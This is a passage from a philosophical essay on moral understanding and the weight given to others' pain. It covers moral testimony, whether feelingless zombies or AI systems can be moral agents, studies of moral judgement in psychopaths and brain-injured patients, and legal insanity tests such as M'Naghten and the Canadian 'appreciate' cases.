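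By this standard, Nora would not understand why the pain deserves 90 points if Irene had told her only the number. If the next week's file concerned a patient who would spend the night fighting for breath, Nora would have to ask Irene again. But if Irene had explained that the patient in pain could not sleep or think about anything else, and that nothing the company did in the morning would make up for it, Nora could probably have handled the new file herself. She could have gained much of what Hills calls understanding before she had ever felt pain.

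In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Most of us would happily let a phone guide us to a restaurant, but he thinks something is wrong with people who let one decide whether they should push a man in front of a trolley. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) surveys possible explanations for this unease. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, people may be unable to pass it on by testimony, or relying on testimony may damage a person's character.

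Howell finds some kinds of reliance more troubling than others. Asking an expert whether an animal can suffer seems harmless, because the question is about non-moral facts. Asking a priest how to balance honesty against respect for one's parents is a little more troubling, although he may only be applying values that the questioner already has. Asking him which values to have is the most troubling. If Nora asks Irene how intense the patient's pain will be, she is asking for expert information, but if she asks whether pain matters at all, she is taking one of her most basic values from Irene.

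Howell's character Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and then reasons impeccably from its answer. Howell thinks Urkel meets Hills's conditions for understanding why particular acts are wrong, yet still lacks something important. Unsophisticated Ursula, by contrast, is poor at explaining herself but reliably feels and does the right thing. Howell concludes that moral deference is a problem because it leaves a person's beliefs largely cut off from her character. So before her accident, Nora could have given the pain the right weight and explained that weight well, even if the belief had little connection with her feelings and motives. The fault would then be in her moral concern rather than in how she weighed the pain.

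Sliwa (2012), *In defense of moral testimony*, describes a man who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. She argues that the call is disturbing because he didn't already know the answer, and that there is nothing wrong with his believing his friend. People often ask for moral advice. A girl who can't tell whether her friends are teasing a classmate or bullying her may reasonably ask someone less biased. Sliwa compares advisers who have had more practice to a doctor who has learned from experience which white patches on an X-ray matter. Irene could be this kind of adviser for Nora.

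The patient needs her painkillers and has no reason to mind how Nora learned that pain is bad. Nora might also be acting for the right reason. Howell imagines two people, Bobby and Sally, who have learned from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, Sally because lying is wrong, and Howell thinks only Sally acts for the right reason. Nora could likewise send the van because the patient is in agony, not because Irene told her to.

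Relying on others would be harder in Nora's office, however, because Paul has felt pain too, and he would tell her to give it 10 points. She would have to decide whether to trust him or Irene. She could check whether Irene had been right about questions Nora could judge for herself, such as broken promises, but that would be only indirect evidence about pain. After the accident, Nora would at least have some experience of her own to compare with what they told her.

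### Moral zombies

Nora at least has other feelings to judge from. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is a creature exactly like a human being in its body and behaviour, but with no experience at all. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that neither such a creature nor an AI system can be a moral agent, someone who can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do.

Véliz argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, and that valuing something requires being able to feel. If a person asks a zombie to get off their foot because it hurts, the zombie may move. But Véliz doubts that it moves for that reason, because it has never felt pain and so does not understand what pain means to the person. She thinks an agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But an agent that has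 never felt anything, she writes, can have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with a number for each one's weight.

The delivery managers' points are numbers of this kind, and a machine could presumably give the patient's pain 90. Véliz's main objection is that the machine would not appreciate what the number stood for. She also doubts that machines would keep getting the weights right. She argues that programmers can give them only rough substitutes for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry, which would forbid vaccinating children. They could add an exception for vaccinations, but new cases would keep turning up. This prediction about how machines will behave is separate from her main objection, and it could be false even if she is right that machines understand nothing.

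Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons already looks dated, because language models now often change their answers when users argue with them. She could reply that the models still do not feel the force of the arguments. She also warned that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it doesn't show that a machine could never understand why an act is wrong.

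In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies to Véliz by imagining a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires except conscious experience, and argues that it could still be a moral agent. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is wrong, and how pain affects people's behaviour. If a shortcut would injure a bystander, the robot could treat that as a reason to go the long way round and weigh it against the time saved. None of the abilities in Hills's account of understanding seems to require feeling either. If a zombie hurt someone, explained why this was wrong, and offered compensation, Semler sees no clear reason to deny that it was responsible.

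Semler also points out that people often understand how much an experience matters without having had anything like it. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz could reply that we know this only because we have suffered ourselves. Semler anticipates this and asks how a little experience of our own could explain our understanding of such different experiences. Someone who has felt ordinary sadness, for instance, should not assume that she understands depression. But Semler accepts that the people in her examples are conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so she claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents.

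Kahane's argument might help them answer it. If Nora's first pain taught her a fact about badness that no description could have taught her, then even a little suffering gives her knowledge that a zombie lacks, and she could use it when thinking about an octopus. If she gained only a new way of grasping what she already knew, the zombie might know as much as she does about how bad suffering is. It could not appreciate suffering the way she can, but it could still give suffering the right moral weight. That would be enough for moral performance, though Véliz and Semler would still disagree about whether it was moral competence.

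A system without feelings would have to get all its evidence about pain from what people and animals say and do. Danziger's patients underestimated pain when nobody in the video showed signs of it. Such a system might make the same mistake about a fish, or about a patient who never complains.

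## Moral judgement without moral concern in psychopathy and brain injury

People, as well as machines, might know how much pain matters without caring about it. Some people hurt others and seem untroubled, and some patients behave badly after a brain injury although they are as intelligent as before. Both groups resemble the indifferent delivery manager, who gives the patient's pain 90 points and agrees that the van ought to leave tonight but feels no pull to send it. Prichard had to judge his patients mostly from conversation and case histories. Modern researchers have tested the moral judgement of people in both groups, so we can ask whether they judge as others do.

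### Must a sincere judgement move the person who makes it?

Motivational internalists think the indifferent manager could not exist, because they hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least some motivation to act on it. The motivation can be weak, so their view allows for the weak-willed manager, who still wants the van to go. But a single amoralist, a person who sincerely makes a moral judgement and is not moved by it at all, would refute the view. Externalists think such a person could exist, because they hold that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

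Internalists point out that motives reliably follow moral judgements. If Irene convinced Paul that the pain mattered more than the money, we would expect him to ring the driver, and if he did nothing we would doubt that he had changed his mind. Externalists can explain this by saying that Paul, like most people, wants to do what is right. Michael Smith objected in 1994 that this gives good people the wrong motive, since Paul would then care about the patient only as a means to doing right. Externalists can answer that he might care about the patient directly as well as about doing right.

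Hume's argument that morality does not come from reason alone relied on the premise that moral judgements influence what people do. A real amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is not moved by them, would weaken that argument. She would also show that a person can judge moral weight correctly and still lack moral concern.

### Moral words in inverted commas

Internalists usually reply that the supposed amoralist is not making a moral judgement. R. M. Hare suggested in 1952 that people can use moral words in inverted commas, to report what others think. When the indifferent manager says that the van "ought" to go, she may mean only that most people would say so. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a reliable device for identifying colours. He could call every ripe tomato red, yet we might doubt that he had fully mastered the word.

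The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, used Maudsley's comparison with colour-blindness. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's description of a patient who could "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands". Sackris finds similar views among recent philosophers. Smith denies that psychopaths really make moral judgements, Jesse Prinz thinks they lack moral concepts or have very different ones, and Victor Kumar thinks they make only "proto" moral judgements.

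This reply needs evidence beyond the missing motivation. If philosophers put a person's moral words in inverted commas just because she is unmoved, nobody could count as an amoralist, and internalism would be safe only because its defenders had ruled out every counterexample in advance. Someone who merely repeats other people's moral opinions should not know how to judge a new kind of case, and should have no moral opinions that differ from theirs.

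*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that bears on whether psychopaths have moral opinions of their own. Researchers gave American online workers a set of moral dilemmas, asking some whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. People with more psychopathic traits might misunderstand society's standards, or they might understand them but hold different ones. The results suggested some of both. If these people only reported what others think, psychopathy should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. But few online workers are psychopaths, so this is only weak evidence about the people philosophers have in mind.

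### Telling moral from conventional wrongs

Researchers usually measure psychopathy in prisons with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person at length, reads their records, and scores 20 items 0, 1 or 2. A total of 30 out of 40 is a common threshold for psychopathy. The checklist includes lack of remorse and callousness, so high scorers lack moral concern almost by definition, at least in the assessor's opinion. The experiments can test whether their moral judgement is unusual too.

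In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes the task he used, which was designed for children. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. They distinguish breaking a convention from committing a moral wrong, which no authority can make acceptable. Most of Blair's psychopaths did not draw this distinction, and they were less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy.

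If he was right, they had missed the relevance of the victim's suffering. But as Levy points out, they tended to treat every transgression as wrong regardless of authority, so they condemned talking in class too strongly and did not excuse hitting. Blair suggested that they wanted to be released and were trying to show that they had learned the rules. If so, they may have known the difference between hitting and talking in class perfectly well.

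Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the task so that this strategy would fail. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half the acts listed would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. Anyone who answered "all of them" would get half the list wrong. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. IQ did, as did some narrower groups of psychopathic traits, apparently including the emotional ones. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

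The new instructions asked offenders to reproduce a classification that other people had already made, and someone who used moral words only in inverted commas might do that very well. The study is good evidence that psychopaths know which acts other people consider moral wrongs, but it can't show that they agree.

Neither version of the task could have detected Paul's mistake. In Blair's stories, one child hits another or pulls her hair, and nobody gains anything worth having. Paul gives pain 10 points, which is enough for him to judge the hitting wrong because nothing counts in its favour. He would also say it was wrong whatever the teacher thought. A test of whether people judge such acts wrong can identify someone who sees no reason against hurting a child, but anyone who gives the child's pain any weight will pass.

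An article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports that juvenile offenders showed a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits do. The article suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may get better at giving socially desirable answers. If the second explanation is right, normal results from adult psychopaths are weaker evidence that their moral reasoning is normal.

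### Dilemmas, where something weighs on each side

A moral dilemma has reasons on both sides, so people who weigh them differently may give different answers. For *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. Seven were impersonal, such as whether to flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 were personal, such as whether to stop the trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. All three groups were more willing to cause harm in the impersonal cases, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. Unlike the other men, the psychopaths had also shown no significant rise in the hormone cortisol during a stressful task. The researchers inferred that normal emotional responses are not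 necessary for judging dilemmas, and that psychopaths know what is wrong but do not care.

The title's claim is too strong for a study of 14 psychopaths. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would help other people, a larger share of psychopaths than of the other men chose to cause it, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. In such a small group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real.

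The men could answer only yes or no, so even a much larger study would have missed many differences in weight. Suppose one man gives the act of killing 90 points and the rescue of five people 10, while another gives them 60 and 40. Both refuse to push, although the second is much closer to changing his mind. Cima and colleagues came closer to measuring weight with a questionnaire about how important it was to keep a promise or not to steal. The psychopaths scored 276 on average, compared with 286 for the healthy men and 290 for the other offenders, but the difference was not significant. However, respondents rated each duty on its own, and it is easy to say that keeping promises is very important.

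The dilemmas also asked "Would you do it?", which is about choice rather than what is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues tested the two separately in 102 students. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the rest in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* similarly separates judgement from feeling. One group lay in a brain scanner and rated how guilty they would feel about everyday wrongs, and a second group of 32 judged how wrong the same acts were. The second group's ratings had no significant link with psychopathic traits. Both studies suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ mainly in moral concern, though the participants were ordinary people, not offenders.

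The largest summary of this work is *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, and others scored the reasons people gave for their moral decisions. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.16 for dilemmas, 0.10 for reasoning and 0.14 overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 54 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would also be in the half with the more unusual answers, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

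Even this estimate may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, which a utilitarian would object to calling a deficit. One of the contributing studies, *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017), tested 191 undergraduates and found no consistent link between psychopathic traits and utilitarian choices.

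The meta-analysis separately examined the most direct evidence about weight, which came from six studies using a questionnaire. People rated how relevant concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty are when they decide whether something is wrong. Psychopathy had a correlation of -0.26 with concern about harm, which was stronger than the overall correlation for dilemmas and reasoning. At that strength, about 58 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would be in the half that cares less about harm. The correlation was -0.17 for fairness and close to zero for loyalty. One of the six studies, *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011), linked psychopathy to less concern about harm and fairness in 222 male offenders.

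Marshall and colleagues kept these results out of their main analysis because psychologists usually regard differences in how people weigh such concerns as preferences, like preferring sweet food to salty. That makes sense when comparing liberals with conservatives, but if Paul gives a patient's agony far too little weight, his mistake will show up mainly on this kind of questionnaire, and researchers will not count it as a deficit. The widely repeated finding that psychopaths judge almost normally therefore depends partly on leaving out the measure most likely to reveal such mistakes.

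In 2020 Rasmus Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed the research again and found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopaths' moral judgement is deficient. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* reports a later study of 443 people that measured moral weight more carefully. In an ordinary dilemma, a willingness to push the man off the footbridge could reflect great concern for the five or indifference to killing. The researchers varied both whether the act did more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required it, to estimate people's sensitivity to each. More psychopathic people seem to have been less sensitive to moral norms, but psychopathy had no reliable relationship with sensitivity to consequences. This looks like a modest difference in the weight given to norms.

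Total scores can also hide differences that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both* found that four groups of traits on the checklist were related to moral decisions in opposite ways. Two offenders with the same total might therefore tend toward different moral decisions, and a study that averaged them would find nothing unusual.

### Accidents and threats

Psychopaths differed more clearly from other prisoners when they judged accidents. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 psychopathic inmates of a Wisconsin prison with 25 inmates who had low psychopathy scores. Each man read 48 short stories and rated an action in each from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable). In one story, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another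 version, the container is labelled "toxic" but holds sugar, so Grace means to kill her friend and fails.

| What happened | Psychopaths' average | Other inmates' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that succeeded | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Intended harm that failed | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm, none intended | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The psychopaths were more lenient only about accidents. The difference in the averages was borderline statistically significant, but it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories. Young and colleagues think most people feel torn about accidents because the agent meant no harm but somebody died. They think psychopaths feel less of this conflict because the victim's suffering affects them less.

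On this explanation, the psychopaths know that the friend died but give her death less weight, though not necessarily too little. Grace made the same mistake as Harman's woman with the cyanide, and many people would say on reflection that she did nothing wrong. Young and colleagues note that people tend to condemn accidents slightly even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The psychopaths' answer may therefore be the more defensible one, even if they reached it by caring less about the victim.

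It is unsurprising that the groups differed on accidents but not on intended harm. Both rated successful intended harm close to 1, the lowest rating available, and a man who thought murder was only half as bad as everyone else does could still circle 1. Accidents fell near the middle of the scale, where a difference in moral weight could show.

In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) suspected that earlier studies had looked at the wrong kind of harm. They asked 40 people, mostly students, whether it would be acceptable to make various statements to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), while their answers to a questionnaire about harm had no significant link with psychopathy. The questionnaire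 and the statements differed in many other ways, so the researchers then wrote dilemmas in which a victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathy again affected judgements about fear more than judgements about physical harm.

Part of this difference may be ignorance. Participants also said how each statement would make them feel, and people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to say that the threats would frighten them. This statistically accounted for some of their leniency. Cardinale and Marsh quote a psychopathic sex offender who said of his victims' fear, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". If he was telling the truth, he was in something like Nora's position before her accident. He knew that his victims were frightened, but he may have undervalued their fear because he didn't know how bad fear is for most people.

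### How far philosophers can rely on these studies

Philosophers have often cited psychopaths as proof that moral judgement requires emotion. In 2017 Jalava and Griffiths criticised these philosophers for relying on a narrow selection of the research. Sackris reports that they also saw no good reason for philosophers to give Blair particular attention. The criticism seems fair, since Blair's study of ten psychopaths became much better known than the later study of 109 offenders, even though the later study removed an obvious reason for participants to give false answers.

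Sackris is equally doubtful about brain scans. Researchers have attributed psychopathy to the amygdala, several parts of the frontal lobes, and the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. One meta-analysis found reduced activity in the amygdala, an area involved in fear, but a later one found no such reduction, although the two included many of the same studies. A scan also would not settle the philosophical question, because unusual activity while someone reads about a killing could accompany either an unusual judgement or an ordinary judgement reached in an unusual way.

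Sackris goes further and argues that moral judgement cannot fail alone because people have no separate faculty for it, only the general ability they use to judge everything else. Esquirol made a similar argument against Prichard, and Sackris's has a similar weakness. A wine critic who loses her sense of smell will judge wine badly but books as well as before, even though she has no separate faculty for judging wine. Likewise, someone with sound general judgement who feels little at other people's distress might give that distress too little weight but judge other matters well.

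### EVR, who could pass the tests

People with brain injuries offer a different kind of evidence, because many of them lived ordinary moral lives beforehand. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant and respected family man. When he was 35, surgeons had removed a tumour from his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. His IQ remained well above average, but he put his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He also lost several jobs and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared the seating, menu and atmosphere of each.

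Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested EVR's social knowledge in 1991. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward situations, predict consequences, and plan how to reach social goals. They also gave him moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. EVR did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later wrote that after listing many good options, EVR added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

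EVR understood the facts well, so ignorance does not explain his conduct. He seems to have misjudged how much each fact mattered. He gave too little weight to the reasons to distrust his business partner and far too much to small differences between restaurants. The tests could not reveal this, because he could list options without having to choose between them, and researchers scored the moral dilemmas on the quality of his reasons, whichever way he decided.

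Most of his mistakes were imprudent, though, and hurt mainly himself and his family. He was not noticeably cruel. The reports show that he felt less than before, and Damasio described him as knowing without feeling. But the reports contain little evidence that he stopped caring about right and wrong in particular.

### Injuries in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex as babies. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. As adults they lied, stole and neglected their own children, and showed little remorse.

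They also did badly on the tests that EVR had passed. When they discussed moral dilemmas, they reasoned much as young children do, mainly about how to avoid punishment. They apparently never acquired ordinary moral understanding, and probably missed what was morally relevant as well as lacking concern, so they are poor examples of people who judge correctly and don't care. The difference between them and EVR suggests that people need this part of the brain more to learn about morality than to remember what they have learned. However, this evidence comes from only two patients, and their injuries were not identical to EVR's.

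### Brain injury and the weight of a killing

In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients who had injured the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people hiding in a cellar unless someone smothers a crying baby. The patients answered most questions as other people did, and they rejected harming others for selfish reasons. But they were much more willing than healthy people, or people with injuries elsewhere in the brain, to kill someone with their own hands to save several others. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of such studies, reports that these patients also decide faster in extreme dilemmas and sweat less while deciding, which suggests a weaker emotional response.

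The patients had read the same story as everyone else and presumably knew that the baby would die, but they seem to have given the act of killing less weight. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* attributes this to weaker empathy for the victim, which makes the thought of harming him less disturbing. Cima and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that emotion raises or lowers the strength of a moral judgement. The patients would then still see killing as bad, but less bad than others do. This result is better evidence for a change in weight than any of the results from psychopaths, though a utilitarian would say that the patients had moved closer to the right answer.

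Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for remembering events and imagining scenes. These patients approved less often than healthy people of sacrificing one person to save several, and skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal. The patients' intelligence or knowledge of the rules seems unlikely to explain the effect of either injury.

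According to the review, ventromedial patients also judge accidents and failed attempts unusually, because they attend mainly to what happened and neglect what the person intended. So they would judge Grace too leniently when she tries to poison her friend and fails. The psychopaths in Wisconsin judged the failed poisoning the same way other inmates did, but were lenient about the accidental one. Both groups have blunted emotions, but they do not seem to have the same moral defect.

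### Roskies's argument against internalism

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like EVR are real amoralists. They learned moral words in the ordinary way before their injuries, and still use them correctly and reason well about moral problems. It would be strange to say that an operation had turned all their moral words into reports of other people's opinions. Yet their behaviour suggested to her that their moral judgements no longer motivated them. She also cited an experiment in which such patients, unlike other people, showed no change in sweating when looking at disturbing pictures.

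Roskies thought that weaker versions of internalism escape the problem only by becoming trivial. Smith allows that a person may judge an act right and remain unmoved if she is practically irrational. But if being practically rational just means being moved by one's own moral judgements, then he is saying only that people are moved by their judgements unless they aren't. Smith can avoid this by describing practical rationality without reference to being moved by moral judgements, which he tries to do by requiring that a person's desires fit together coherently.

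Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the tests had measured the wrong kind of judgement. EVR could say what a man with a dying wife should do, but internalism is mainly about what people think they themselves ought to do in their current situation. He may have reasoned well in Damasio's office but never reached a clear judgement when he faced a real decision, in which case he had no judgement that could have failed to motivate him. Kennett and Fine also doubted that sweating is a good measure of motivation. The patients in the picture experiment did react when the researchers asked them to describe what they saw, so they had not lost these responses altogether.

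This reply is convincing about EVR. He said he still wouldn't know what to do, which sounds as if he hadn't reached a verdict, whereas an amoralist would know and not care. The 2007 dilemmas also count against Roskies, because she needed patients with normal moral judgement, and the patients given those dilemmas judged abnormally when the case involved killing someone by hand.

A psychopath who judges normally might then be a better candidate. The offenders who sorted moral wrongs correctly had committed serious crimes, and some may have believed at the time that they were doing wrong. But an internalist claims only that such a belief brings some motivation, which may be too weak to stop the act. A man who robbed a shopkeeper may have felt slightly reluctant but wanted the money much more, and none of these experiments could have detected that reluctance.

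## Understanding and appreciation in criminal law and medicine

Criminal courts and hospitals deal with people who seem to know the facts but misjudge them. A jury may have to decide whether to convict a man who knew he was killing someone but saw nothing wrong with it, and a doctor may have to decide whether to feed a patient who refuses food even though she knows she could die. Judges have to rule on such cases while philosophers still disagree about them, so they have written tests of what a person must know, understand or appreciate.

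### The M'Naghten Rules

In 1843, after M'Naghten's acquittal, English judges told the House of Lords that everyone is presumed sane. To rebut the presumption, the defence must show that a disease of the mind gave the accused a defect of reason, and that because of this defect he did not know the nature and quality of his act or did not know that it was wrong. In a standard example, a man who cuts a woman's throat believing that he is slicing a loaf of bread does not know the nature of his act.

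Under the Rules, a defendant needs very little moral judgement to count as knowing that his act was wrong. In *R v Keal* (2022), the English Court of Appeal considered a man who had attacked his parents and grandmother and said the Devil had told him to. It held that the insanity defence is available on this ground only if the defendant knew neither that his act was against the law nor that reasonable people would think it morally wrong. Someone can learn both facts without caring about the victim. Townley knew that he had broken the law, so he would fail this test for insanity today.

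The judges of 1843 also said that if a defendant's only disorder was a delusion, the court should judge him as if the delusion were true. If he killed a man he thought was about to kill him, he would go free, because people may defend themselves. If he killed a man he thought had ruined his reputation, he would be guilty, because even a real slander would not justify a killing. Under this rule, the court accepts the defendant's version of the facts but not his view of how much they matter. M'Naghten himself might have hanged under it, since persecution by the Tories would hardly have justified shooting Peel's secretary.

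The Rules still govern the insanity defence in England and Wales, and many American states use a version of them. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, says one reason for excusing insane defendants is that punishment can't deter people who can't control themselves or can't understand that their conduct is wrong by society's standards. By that reasoning, knowledge is enough for guilt, because a man who cares nothing for his victims may still leave them alone if he knows the penalty.

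### From "know" to "appreciate"

Critics of the Rules thought "know" was too narrow, because a severely ill person may be able to recite that killing is wrong. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model statutes, offered a wider test in its Model Penal Code. Under this test, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity*, a person is not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, he "lacks substantial capacity" to appreciate the criminality or wrongfulness of his conduct, or to conform it to the law. The last clause covers people like Hughes's kleptomaniacs, who could not stop themselves.

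If appreciating wrongfulness means feeling its force, a callous killer could claim that he never appreciated the wrongfulness of his act. The Code therefore excludes any abnormality "manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise anti-social conduct". Victorian judges had feared that doctors would diagnose moral insanity from wickedness alone, and this clause forbids that. But a lawyer can argue that psychopathy is not manifested "only" by such conduct, because the psychopathy checklist also scores callousness. Whether this should help the defendant depends on whether an assessor's impression of callousness is evidence of illness or just more evidence of bad character.

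Most federal courts used some form of the Code's test until 1982, when a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, public anger at the verdict led many states and the federal government to return to a stricter standard based on M'Naghten. Congress removed the clause about self-control in 1984 but kept the word "appreciate". Under New York's statute, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Insanity*, the test is whether the defendant lacked substantial capacity to "know or appreciate" what he was doing or that it was wrong. The statute does not specify how much feeling, if any, appreciation involves.

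### Canadian courts on feeling for the victim

Canada's Criminal Code exempted from conviction anyone whom disease of the mind had made incapable of "appreciating" the nature and quality of an act or of "knowing" that it was wrong. In *R. v. Simpson* (1977), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a man could appreciate an act even if he lacked normal feeling for its victims, and even if a disease of the mind caused that lack of feeling. The court observed that many people who repeatedly commit serious crimes lack such feelings.

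The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Cooper* (1979) concerned a man with a lifelong psychiatric history who had strangled a fellow patient. The court said that someone may know what he is physically doing without appreciating it, because appreciating an act involves estimating and understanding its consequences. A man might know that his hands are around a woman's neck but be too ill to understand that he will kill her. The court ordered a new trial.

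Kjeldsen was a psychopath who killed a woman by hitting her with a rock. According to the Alberta Court of Appeal's *R. v. Kjeldsen* (1980), medical evidence showed that he understood the blow would kill her, although his psychological responses to the act were inappropriate. The trial judge had told the jury that psychopathy was a disease of the mind, so the insanity defence depended largely on what "appreciate" meant. The appeal court held that Kjeldsen had appreciated his act, and the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Kjeldsen* (1981) confirmed that a person appreciates an act if they are aware of its physical nature and consequences.

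For these courts, appreciating an act means little more than understanding the facts about it, including its consequences. They did not ask how much the woman's death mattered to Kjeldsen. They also counted only physical consequences, which left out some of the facts. Under Canadian law, a killer who foresees a death appreciates his act even if he has little idea of the victim's terror before it, perhaps because he has rarely felt afraid himself.

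Courts have since widened the defence somewhat through the other half of the test. In *R. v. Chaulk* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada considered two teenagers who had killed a man. They knew that the law forbade it but believed they had the power to rule the world and were above ordinary laws. The court decided that "wrong" meant morally wrong by society's standards, not just illegal, and that a defendant could not substitute his own moral code. In *R. v. Oommen* (1994), it added that a defendant must have been able to apply his knowledge of right and wrong rationally when he acted. That helps someone who knows that murder is wrong but whose delusions persuade him that this killing is justified. It would not obviously help Kjeldsen, whose reasoning was not impaired. Some Canadian courts now read the *Oommen* test more strictly than they did at first.

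### Two killers and a dog

Kansas law requires even less understanding for criminal responsibility than the M'Naghten Rules do. James Kahler shot and killed his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters. A defence expert testified that he had temporarily "completely lost control", according to the Federalist Society. The jury could consider mental illness only as evidence that he lacked the mental state the crime required, such as the intention to kill a person, so it did not matter whether he could tell right from wrong.

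The Supreme Court upheld this law by six votes to three in *Kahler v. Kansas* in March 2020 (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 18-6135*). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Kahler v. Kansas*, held that the Constitution does not require a state to acquit everyone whose illness prevented them from recognising that their crime was morally wrong. Kansas lets a defendant raise his illness later, to argue for a shorter sentence or for commitment to a hospital.

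Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent compared two imaginary killers, both severely ill. One shoots a person he mistakes for a dog. The other shoots a person because he thinks a dog ordered him to. ABA Journal's *Traditional insanity defense isn't constitutionally required, SCOTUS rules* quotes Breyer's conclusion that the traditional defence protects both men, while Kansas can convict the second.

The man who mistakes his victim for a dog lacks a fact, like Harman's woman with the cyanide. He never intended to kill a person, so even Kansas must acquit him of murder. The man who believes a dog ordered him to kill knows that his victim is a person and will die, but he fails to judge that an order from a dog is no reason to kill anyone. He doesn't have all the facts either, because the dog gave no order. But if we treat his delusion as true, as the judges of 1843 recommended, the killing is still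 wrong, so his mistake about the dog can't fully explain his moral mistake.

Breyer had put this pair of cases to two attorneys four times at oral argument. In *Kahler v. Kansas*, Gleckel takes Breyer's point to be that the Kansas test draws an arbitrary line. The line does match a real distinction between getting the facts wrong and getting their moral importance wrong. But Breyer could accept that and still object, because illness caused both men's errors, and the man who obeyed the dog could no more help his than the other man could. Harman denies that moral ignorance excuses people, but her example is a ruthless businessman who is sane.

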